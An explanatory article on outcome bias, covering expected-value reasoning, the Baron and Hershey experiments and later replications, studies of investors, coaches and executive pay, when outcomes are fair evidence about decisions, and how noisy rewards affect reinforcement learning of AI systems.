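# Outcome bias: judging the quality of a decision separately from its result

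## Decisions, outcomes and luck

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options, information and aims the decision-maker had at the time. It differs from the quality of the result, because results also depend on things that nobody controlled or could have known. A surgeon may recommend the operation with the best prospects and lose the patient, and a driver may run a red light and get home early. People nevertheless tend to rate the same choice higher after a good result than after a bad one, which psychologists call outcome bias. The distinction between decisions and results matters wherever someone judges, pays, punishes or trains a decision-maker by results, including in hospitals, courts, investment firms and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

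Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the French theologian Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people blame someone who acted wisely for bad results that came about by chance. They also quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet, so a verdict on it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome." Edwards considered this elementary, as decision analysts do. Ronald Howard, the engineer who coined the term "decision analysis", defined a good decision as a logical one based on the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, according to Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision*. He defined a good outcome as one that is profitable or otherwise highly valued.

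### The parts of a decision

A decision is a choice among options that the chooser commits to. According to *What is a decision?*, Howard called it "an irrevocable allocation of resources" in 1966, which separates a decision from a plan that someone may still drop. *Decision Theory* (Hansson, 1994) sets out the standard representation, in which the chooser has a list of options, and facts outside the chooser's control, called states of nature, also affect what happens. Each pairing of an option with a state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how well it serves the chooser's aims.

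Hansson's example is whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 15 in any weather: dry clothes, heavy bag. Leaving it at home has a utility of 18 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability:

expected value = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

With a 10 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, compared with 15 for carrying it. With a 50 percent chance, the expected value of leaving it at home falls to 9, so carrying it is better. The two options have equal expected values when the chance of rain is one in six.

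Suppose the forecast gave a 10 percent chance of rain, the walker left the umbrella at home, and it rained. The soaking is the realized outcome, the one result that occurred out of those that could have followed the decision. Ex ante, with what the walker knew before the outcome, leaving the umbrella was the better choice by 16.2 to 15. Ex post, with the outcome known, it was worse by 0 to 15. Both calculations are correct, but only the ex ante one measures decision quality. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home despite a 50 percent forecast has therefore chosen badly, even if the walker stays dry.

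In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the retired government statistician Mark Otto compares judging a past decision by its result to grading last week's forecast against this week's smoothed curve. A one-step-ahead forecast uses only the data available at the time, so it lags for a few periods when a series suddenly jumps. A smoothed estimate also uses later data, so it follows the jump as if the change had been obvious all along. Television poker viewers also have information the players lacked when they see everyone's hidden cards and feel sure they would have played the hand better.

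### Two options and two hundred people

Two bets each win or lose 100. Option A wins with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.3. Everyone involved knows these odds.

- Expected value of A: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60
- Expected value of B: 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40

For anyone who prefers more money to less, A is the better choice, since it offers the same two results with better odds. Yet if 100 people choose each option, about 20 of those who chose well will lose and about 30 of those who chose badly will win. Otto's column has a name for each of the four combinations:

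| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision (A) | about 80 people: "deserved win" | about 20 people: "bad beat" |
| Bad decision (B) | about 30 people: "dumb luck" | about 70 people: "just deserts" |

An evaluator who sees only the results, and treats every win as a good decision and every loss as a bad one, will misjudge about 50 of the 200 people. These are the 30 of the 110 winners who chose badly and the 20 of the 90 losers who chose well. Results in this example carry information about the decisions, since most winners chose A, but judging any single person by the result alone would be wrong a quarter of the time.

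How often results mislead depends on variance, which measures how widely the possible results scatter around their expected value. It is the average squared distance from the expected value, weighted by probability. For A this is 0.8 × 40² + 0.2 × 160² = 6,400, and for B it is 8,400. The square roots, 80 and about 92, are the standard deviations, which are in the same units as the bets. The expected values of A and B differ by 100, so the scatter of a single result is nearly as large as the difference between choosing well and choosing badly. If one person takes A and another takes B, and their luck is independent, the person who took A does better 56 percent of the time, the two tie 38 percent of the time, and the person who took B does better 6 percent of the time.

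Results are a better guide to the quality of a decision when the choice is repeated many times. Someone who takes A a hundred times, with independent results, finishes around +6,000, give or take about 800. Someone who takes B a hundred times finishes around −4,000, give or take about 900. These ranges are so far apart that one can almost always tell from the totals who chose better. In this sense, as the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* puts it, better decisions lead to better outcomes on average but guarantee nothing in a single case. Its everyday example is an applicant who is rejected for an appealing job but would sensibly apply again if a similar post came up.

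Otto considers "dumb luck" the most harmful of the four cells, because success rewards a flawed process before anyone has noticed the flaw. A person who loses on A and switches to B gives up 100 in expected value per round, and so does a person who wins on B and stays with it. People are less likely to catch the second mistake, because it is usually a loss that prompts them to look back at the decision. Baron and Hershey observe that people do not usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

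### What expected value leaves open

Poker players call the habit of judging a hand by who won it "resulting", and the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term to warn managers against it. The guide also describes the correct choice in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 percent. This is true only when the amounts at stake are equal. A bet that wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of −11. A person who takes it repeatedly will win most of the time but probably lose money in the end.

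An evaluator may also need to convert sums of money into utility, because a given sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm. Suppose a person may either decline to bet or take option A, which has an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of losing 100. Someone whose entire savings are 101 would have 201 after a win and 1 after a loss. On Bernoulli's formula, the expected utility of the bet is 0.8 × ln 201 + 0.2 × ln 1, or about 4.24. Keeping the 101 has a utility of 4.62, so declining is the better decision. Someone with 1,000 should accept, since the bet gives 6.96 against 6.91 for declining. The odds and stakes are the same for both people, but their aims and circumstances differ, so an evaluator has to establish a person's aims before judging the choice.

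A harder dispute is whether expected value is the right yardstick for a one-off decision. The usual defence is that chance levels out in the long run. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, choosing the lower expected number will save about 100 lives a year. He contrasts this with a single choice between a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 probability of one that kills one person. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but chance cannot level out in a single case, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to maximize expected utility there in isolation. His partial answer is to treat the choice as one of a large class, such as all decisions about regulating chemicals, and to adopt the rule for the class.

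The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists a second family of arguments, the representation theorems, which do not rely on repetition. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Whether every rational person must satisfy those conditions is debated. None of this affects the comparison of A with B, because A is better on any of these views, but it matters for rare disasters, where a reasonable evaluator may want to consider the worst case as well as the average.

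### The decision, the decision-maker and the loss

Suppose a financial adviser invests a client's money and loses it. People may ask whether the decision was good, whether the adviser is skilled, and who should bear the loss. They often answer these questions together, although each depends on different facts.

Whether the decision was good depends on the options, the odds and the client's aims at the time. It was a good decision if the client could afford the loss and wanted the money to grow.

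An adviser's skill is a lasting tendency to choose well across many situations. An adviser who picks the better option nine times in ten is still skilled the one time they choose poorly. One sound decision is weak evidence of skill, and one result is even weaker evidence because it also depends on luck.

Who should bear a loss depends on contracts, law and morality. An insurer pays for a fire even if nobody decided badly, and an adviser who guaranteed a client's capital owes the money even if the investment was a wise bet. Many people believe we should be morally judged only for what we can control, yet they blame a careless driver who hits a child more than an equally careless driver who encounters nobody. Philosophers since Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel have called this moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as correct moral judgment of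 a person for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond that person's control.

Researchers also have to separate judgments of decision quality from judgments of blame. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was greater. Baron and Hershey do not accept this as proof that people misjudged the quality of the driver's decisions, because the participants may have been answering a question about blame. They add that it often makes sense to punish heavier damage more heavily, because outsiders seldom know what the driver knew and severe harm is some evidence of negligence. In their own experiments, they therefore asked participants to rate the quality of the thinking and told them everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

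### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system has a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and a reward, a number that scores an action's result. In training, the system makes many attempts, sampling its actions from the policy, and an algorithm then makes actions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick stocks this way. For each input, a day's financial news and market data, the model made eight attempts, each time writing out its reasoning and choosing a portfolio. The basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of a market index. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight and shifted the model toward the attempts that beat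 it. Reinforcement learning descends in part from decision analysis. Howard also invented policy iteration, an early procedure for improving a policy step by step, and OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) traces reinforcement learning directly to that work and to Richard Bellman's.

This kind of training has recently advanced most where a computer can check the answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) lists mathematical proofs, unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works) and executable code as examples, and notes that a large class of tasks has no such checker. An agent that trades, treats patients, negotiates or plans deliveries often works without one. Its developers see a single result and have no way to look up whether the choice was right. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting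 Failure*, point out that companies are deploying agents for clinical triage, financial operations and logistics, but evaluations based on task success cannot separate a sound decision from a lucky one. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, met the same difficulty when studying insurance-claims triage by language models. Helzner argues that a key of realized outcomes "measures the wrong thing", but no ready-made key of correct choices existed, and building one would have meant paying experts who disagree with each other.

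In training, the algorithm changes the system in response to each grade, even a mistaken one. Sun and colleagues write the market reward as r = r* + ξ, where r* is the part justified by the reasoning and ξ is random noise. The algorithm receives only the sum. Suppose it compares four attempts at option A with four at option B, each with independent luck. B comes out ahead in about 3 percent of comparisons, and over many rounds the policy will settle on A. If instead A wins with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45, B comes out ahead in about 26 percent and ties in another 26 percent, so learning is much slower and more erratic.

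Extra attempts help average out luck only if luck affects each one independently. In the stock-picking set-up, all eight attempts for a given day face the same ten days of market history. Subtracting the group's average removes a general rise or fall in the market, as Sun and colleagues intend. But if an unforeseeable takeover bid lifts one company's shares, every attempt that happened to hold them gains. Eighty attempts for that day would face the same bid, so only adding more days, with different chance events, could average out its effect.

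## Outcome bias in experiments and in the field

To show outcome bias, an experimenter must keep a decision and the information behind it fixed and change only the result. Baron and Hershey therefore told raters what the decision-maker had known, including the probability of each possible result, along with the actual result. Stating the probabilities also limited the role of hindsight bias, in which people who know a result think it was more predictable than it was.

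### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read this case twice, with other cases in between. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

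Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successes averaged 0.70 points higher than failures. The students rated the success higher in 44 percent of pairs, the failure higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in 46 percent. Many of them said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. One pair showed no bias. In that pair, a physician who ordered a worthless test scored about the same whether the patient recovered (1.15) or not (1.20).

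The later experiments varied the decisions and the ratings.

| Experiment | Raters | Decisions | What they rated | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | medical | quality of thinking, −3 to 3 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | medical | quality of thinking, −30 to 30 | +3.50 to +4.97, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | gambles for money | quality of thinking, −30 to 30 | +9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | medical | quality of thinking, −30 to 30; competence, 0 to 100 | +2.90; +3.41 |
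| 5 | 111 | choices between decks of cards | willingness to let the person choose for them | 18 of 56 more willing after wins, 5 of 55 after losses |

The average effects in the first four experiments range from about 3 to 17 percent of the full scale and are largest for the gambles. This counts against the idea that raters were guessing at facts the questionnaire left out. A rater might imagine that a physician knew more than the description mentioned, but a fair roulette wheel settled the gambles. In one case a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. When he gambled, raters gave him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected his rating even when he turned it down. He scored 15.1 for taking the sure $200 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

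The fourth experiment addressed two other possible explanations. Raters might have blamed the physician's surgical skill, so the instructions stated that other hospital staff carried out every procedure. Raters might also have taken "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly, so Baron and Hershey asked the students afterwards whether outcomes should count and used only the ratings of those who said no. When the outcome was good, these students still rated the decision higher and predicted that the physician would be more competent in future.

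Raters were unreliable in describing how they had judged. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, yet each had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment and its pilot, some students who defended counting outcomes treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

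It is less clear why a result sways people who consider it irrelevant. Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments on one side, so that a death in surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection. In the second experiment, students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each choice. A good result shifted these ratings in favour of the choice when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had or when the decision concerned a test. Attention therefore explains at most part of the bias. People may also be applying the often useful rule of thumb that bad results come from bad decisions, even when they already know everything they could learn from the result.

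The fifth experiment measured trust, including in cases where the worse decision had the better result. Students in Baron's course on decision-making imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. Half the cards in an ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in a second, "mystery" deck. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. If every mix was equally likely beforehand, the chance of red on the next draw from the mystery deck was two in three after a red card and one in three after a black one, compared with one in two for the ordinary deck. Switching was therefore a mistake after a win and correct after a loss. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

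### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case from the first experiment with 692 online participants, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

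Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Aiyer and colleagues' replication found a d of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the 1988 study. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the older ones come from pairs of ratings by the same people. The raw differences are easier to compare, since both studies used the same seven-point scale. The difference for the physician was 1.36 points in the replication and 0.90 in the original; for the patient, it was 0.86 and 0.25.

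The original experiment used a within-participants design, in which the same person rated both versions. A gap between the two ratings therefore shows that the result changed that person's judgment. Differences in how people use the scale cancel out, so a small sample can reveal a small effect. But raters may remember and repeat their earlier answer, which narrows the gap, or they may guess what the experiment is about. The replication used a between-participants design, in which each person rated only one version. This prevents repeated answers and makes the purpose harder to guess. The design also resembles ordinary life, where a hospital board, for example, learns only what happened to the patient. But the gap exists only between groups, so researchers can't identify any particular rater's answer as biased. Neither study included raters who learned no result, so the findings don't show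 whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

In Baron and Hershey's first four experiments, raters saw both results of the same decision and still showed the bias, although they rated many pairs equally. The raw gaps were smaller in 1988 than in Aiyer and colleagues' online study, as would be expected if seeing both versions reduced the bias. However, the two samples also differed in other ways, and the online participants had to answer the question "Was the operation successful?" correctly before giving their rating. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn extra attention to the result. Baron and Hershey placed matching cases as far apart in the list as they could, so a stricter test would print the two versions side by side and ask for both ratings at once.

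The replication differs from the original most sharply on whether outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every version, and only 44 people chose 1 or 2. Most participants therefore seem to have been following a principle they accepted, even if it was a mistaken one. The 44 people who chose 1 or 2 also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). This is weaker evidence than the main result because the group is small and its members gave their view only after learning how the operation had gone. That knowledge affected participants' views on whether outcomes should count, with an average answer of 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure.

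Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants to rate how responsible the decision-maker was, on a scale from 1 to 7. They expected higher ratings after a failure, as in studies of road accidents. Instead, ratings averaged 6.01 after successes and 5.51 after failures, so participants may have understood responsibility as credit. Participants also held patients more responsible than physicians. Responsibility did not explain the outcome bias. In an unplanned analysis, participants were more inclined to say that most people would choose the operation when it had succeeded, and this belief accounted for about 15 percent of the effect.

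Participants' written reasons suggest how a result can change which arguments come to mind. Some raised ethical concerns about the physician's decision, mostly that the choice belonged to the patient. That objection is equally good whether the operation succeeds or fails, but 29 of 175 people raised ethical concerns when it had failed, compared with 16 of 177 when it had succeeded.

### Paying agents for lucky investments

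Raters in these studies lost nothing by being wrong, but in a laboratory experiment at Tilburg in the Netherlands, evaluators paid for rewards out of their own earnings. The experimenters paired 134 students as investors and agents. In each of five rounds, the agent divided the investor's 100 points between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one, which had a one-in-three chance of returning three and a half times the stake and otherwise returned nothing. The investor saw how much the agent had put at risk and could then reward the agent with up to 100 points from a separate fund. Thirty-four investors set the reward before learning the result, and 33 set it afterwards.

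Investors who rewarded the agent before the result was known gave about 19 points on average, whether or not the asset later paid off. Those who knew the result gave 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. The first group provides a baseline, which the medical studies lacked, and shows that a win added about 10 points to the reward and a loss took away about 8. Investors dealt with the same agent throughout, so they had a reason to encourage the level of risk they wanted, but rewarding luck did not serve that purpose.

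Generosity, the main alternative explanation, does not fully explain the payments. Investors who have just won are richer and may think it fair to share the gain. But if generosity were the only cause, investors who lost a little should have paid more than those who lost a lot, and they did not. A second experiment removed such motives, and the result still affected judgments. In a third, investors told their agents how much to invest, and were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

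Evaluators may judge a decision by its result partly because they are unsure what a good decision looks like. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* describes investment tasks that some participants completed with advice and others without. Advice that removed doubt about the quality of a decision could eliminate the bias in quality ratings, especially after bad results. However, for decisions they considered equally good, participants with advice reacted more strongly emotionally to bad results than participants without advice did.

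### Coaches after narrow defeats

People also judge their own decisions by results, and this affects what they choose next. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) describes an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Before a second round, 23 percent of those who had a bad result switched to the worse investment, compared with 2 percent of those who had a good result. Lefgren and colleagues looked for similar behaviour among professional coaches, whose careers depend on choosing well.

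Their test relies on close games. In their model, a coach is unsure which of two game plans suits the team and revises that belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The evidence is P, the team's points minus its opponent's. If the right plan averages h, the wrong plan averages ℓ, and results scatter around both with standard deviation σ, then

new odds that the plan is right = old odds × exp[(h − ℓ)(2P − h − ℓ) / 2σ²]

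In this formula, a one-point win and a one-point loss provide almost the same evidence. A coach with outcome bias also multiplies the odds by some factor k, greater than 1, after any win, and divides them by k after any loss. Suppose the right plan wins by 5 points on average, the wrong one loses by 5, σ is 12, and the coach is 60 percent sure of the current plan. An unbiased coach will be 62 percent sure after a one-point win and 58 percent sure after a one-point loss, and will keep the plan either way. A biased coach with a k of 1.5 will be 71 percent sure after the win but only 48 percent sure after the loss, and so will abandon the plan after the loss. (This example ignores the model's allowance for the right plan changing between games.) Outcome bias should therefore appear as a sudden jump in how often coaches change strategy when a narrow win becomes a narrow loss.

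Lefgren and colleagues first examined 5,661 games of American professional football over 25 seasons. A team's share of passing plays carried over to the next game more than twice as strongly after a win as after a loss, and more strongly after a narrow win than after a narrow loss. Coaches even revised the offence in response to how well the defence had played.

Their later article in Management Science, also called *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches changed strategy more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins, even when a loss had been expected. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, an account by one of the economists, the data covered more than 20,000 games, and coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that lost by one point had nearly the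 same record over the previous five games and the next five as teams that won by one point. A BYU press release, *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, gives a larger gap, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may define a narrow game differently.

Coaches also responded to how well their opponents shot free throws, which was almost pure luck and which the defending team cannot obstruct. When opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. The effect is small, but the opponents' accuracy was not consistent from game to game, so the coach could learn almost nothing from it.

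Career pressure is the main rival explanation. Lefgren and colleagues note that a football coach's risk of dismissal depends strongly on the number of games won, and that teams fire coaches partly for results outside the coaches' control. A coach who expects this may change the line-up to show the owners a response, without believing that the old line-up was wrong. The outcome bias would then lie with the owners. In either case the team suffers. BYU reports an estimate from the economists' model that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season.

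In *Replication*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) reproduced the result for men's professional basketball and also found outcome bias in the top women's league, college basketball and professional football. The bias had weakened over time in some instances.

### Executive pay and ethical judgments

Company boards may also mistake luck for skill when they set pay. According to Lefgren and colleagues' summary, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that chief executives earn more when share prices rise for reasons outside their control. Mistaking luck for skill would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. When a whole industry prospers, rival firms may offer executives more, and a board may have to match those offers. The paper's title, *Are CEOs rewarded for luck? The ones without principals are*, suggests another explanation. Principals are the owners for whom an executive works.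 If no owner is watching closely, executives may be able to take extra pay in good years even if nobody has misjudged their performance. Pay for luck is therefore weaker evidence of outcome bias than the Tilburg rewards, where the evaluators knew the odds and decided the payments themselves.

Researchers have also found outcome effects in ratings of ethics. Lefgren and colleagues cite Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), who studied ethically questionable choices, and Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010), who studied decisions that benefit one person while causing greater harm to another. Such ratings are harder to interpret than ratings of the thinking behind a bet. Someone who condemns an act more severely after it has hurt someone may have misjudged the decision, or may believe that actual harm makes an act worse, as defenders of moral luck do. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and colleagues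 (2016) in which evaluators showed less outcome bias when the experimenters emphasized the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating.

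## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

In the 1988 experiments, raters knew everything that the physician or gambler had known, so the result could teach them nothing more about the decision. Evaluators outside the laboratory are seldom so well informed. The argument against using outcomes runs as follows:

1. Decision quality depends only on the options, aims and information that the decision-maker had at the time.
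2. The evaluator knows all of these.
3. The result therefore adds nothing to what the evaluator knows about decision quality.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But evaluators often do not know what the decision-maker knew, and the result can help them infer it.

### Information the evaluator lacks

Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Only the decision-maker has "actor information", such as how a patient looked during an examination, and only the evaluator has "judge information", which usually includes the result. Both have "joint information", such as a published death rate. If there is no actor information, the result is irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

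Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with chest pain and writes almost nothing in the chart. If the patient collapses an hour later, a reviewer has some reason to suspect that the doctor missed a warning sign, because such collapses are more common after bad decisions than after good ones. The collapse did not make the decision bad, and it would add no evidence about the decision if the reviewer had a recording of the whole examination.

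Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes, and consider it especially reasonable when decision-makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew. An evaluator who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision. A result can also improve the next decision without changing the judgment of the last one. In the fifth experiment, for example, drawing a red card from the mystery deck was a reason to stay with that deck, but it did not make the first choice any better.

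Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that the practice was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of this fallacy is concluding that it rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. The probabilistic version would be concluding that a decision was probably good because good decisions usually turn out well and this one did.

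Whether it is a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome depends on how strong a conclusion the evaluator draws. Suppose 10 percent of decisions are good, and good decisions succeed 80 percent of the time while bad ones succeed 30 percent of the time. A success is then evidence that the decision was good, but it only raises the probability from 10 percent to about 23 percent, so the decision was still probably bad.

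A result can be evidence of a decision's quality without being a direct measure of it. Helzner considers outcomes a direct measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that decision-makers have proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities.

### The new surgeon

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move an evaluator. Suppose a hospital hires a surgeon who is equally likely to be of a better kind, whose patients survive 90 percent of the time, or a weaker kind, whose patients survive 80 percent of the time. The first patient's result changes the probability that the surgeon is of the better kind:

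after a death: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.33

after a survival: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

A death is stronger evidence about a surgeon than a survival is, because a death is twice as likely with the weaker kind of surgeon, whereas a survival is only one-eighth more likely with the better kind. It would take six survivals to offset one death. An evaluator who reacts more strongly to a death than to a survival is therefore not necessarily biased.

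Even so, the death should have little effect on expectations for the next patient. The expected survival rate was 85 percent before the first operation. It falls to 83.3 percent if the patient dies and rises to 85.3 percent if the patient survives. One death would not justify a hospital in concluding that the surgeon was dangerous.

Suppose thousands of earlier operations have established that this surgeon's success rate is 90 percent. The starting probability of the better kind is then 1 instead of 0.5, and the calculation after a death becomes (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.2) = 1. The death doesn't change this probability, because a surgeon with a 90 percent success rate loses one patient in ten. Reviewers may still look for a specific error in the operation, but the death is no longer evidence about the surgeon's general skill.

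Suppose careful physicians recommend an operation only to patients with a 95 percent chance of surviving it, while careless physicians recommend it to patients with an 85 percent chance. If a physician is equally likely to have been careful or careless, a patient's death lowers the probability that the advice was careful from 0.50 to 0.25. An evaluator who already knows from full examination notes how careful the physician was should not lower that probability because the patient died.

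### Proportionate and excessive reactions

One way to detect an excessive reaction is to ask evaluators beforehand what they would believe after each possible result. These later beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the present belief. In the surgeon example they do, since 0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.33 is 0.50. If an evaluator would move to 0.70 after a survival and 0.20 after a death, the average is 0.625, which is inconsistent with a starting belief of 0.50. An evaluator who would move to 0.55 after a survival and 0.22 after a death passes this check, because the average is 0.50, but still overreacts to both results. A full test needs an estimate of how much more often good decision-makers succeed than bad ones.

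Outcome bias is easiest to test for when the outcome should have no effect on the judgment. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) created this situation in a laboratory. Each agent paid to raise a principal's chance of winning a prize, and luck then determined whether the principal won. Principals could pay to punish their agents. They had seen exactly how much effort the agent had made, so the result gave them no further information about it. Yet principals who also knew the result punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations.

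Third parties with no stake in the prize punished bad luck just as much, so disappointment at losing the prize cannot be the whole explanation. Brownback and Kuhn also showed other third parties one agent's effort and luck in one round, and paid them for accurate guesses about that agent's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses by as much as a quarter-standard-deviation drop in observed effort. Bad luck therefore led people to false conclusions about the agent, but it affected punishment much more.

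Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know everything an evaluator saw, so they have to look for results that are close to random. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared football shots that went in off a goalpost with shots from similar positions that hit a post and stayed out. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), the scorers and non-scorers did not differ significantly in average performance. Scorers nevertheless got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The higher ratings may partly reflect gratitude for the goal. Playing time is better evidence of a mistake because it is a decision about the next match, although a coach may also want to reward a scorer.

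A lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. Coaches know less about new players, so an informative result should change their opinion of a new player more. Here they seem to have reacted the same way to a result that carried almost no information.

Other patterns that look like bias are harder to interpret. Brownback and Kuhn cite a finding by Sarsons (2017) that the same outcome changes primary-care doctors' opinions of male and female specialists differently. Bayes' rule allows this when the doctors' starting beliefs differ by gender, so demonstrating bias requires showing either that those beliefs were unjustified or that the doctors departed from the rule. Lasting rewards for early luck do not prove error either. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) show mathematically that an organization trying to pick the abler of two people should favour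 the one who performs better early on, even when noise is much larger than the differences in ability.

Evaluators can also react too little to outcomes. *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* (Peecher and Piercey, 2008) reports both outcome bias and "reverse outcome bias" in judgments of auditors. Telling evaluators to ignore all outcomes would make underreaction worse when they lack important information.

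### Paying for results

A payment rule is also meant to influence what people do before the result is known. Economists study this as a relationship between principals and agents, such as employers and employees. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström analysed agents whose private actions change the probabilities of different outcomes. His Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists two cases with simple solutions. If the principal can verify the agent's choice, a fixed wage is best. If the agent does not mind risk, they can pay the principal a fixed rent and keep the proceeds. In other cases, the contract has to balance incentives against the cost of exposing the agent to risk.

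Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if a manager works hard and 0.5 if she does not. The utility of her pay is its square root, working hard costs her 3 units of utility, and another job would give her 17. An employer who could see her effort would pay a fixed 400 for hard work, since √400 − 3 = 17. An employer who sees only the result cannot do this, because she would take the 400 and relax. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worth her while pays 484 after a success and 144 after a failure. The square roots of these sums are 22 and 12, so her expected utility is:

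- With hard work: 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 − 3 = 17
- Without it: 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 12 = 17

A slightly larger gap between the two payments would break the tie in favour of hard work. The employer now pays 416 on average, and the extra 16 compensates the manager for the risk.

An employer who offers this contract can predict that the manager will work hard, and will therefore attribute a failure to bad luck. The employer must still pay only 144 after a failure, because a manager who could count on 484 either way would have no reason to make the effort. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) points out that such contracts penalize people for bad results even when everyone knows they chose well. *Don't punish yourself for bad luck*, a forum post on the same model, notes that calling the lower wage a punishment is a matter of framing, since the employer could equally describe the higher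 wage as a share in the firm's success.

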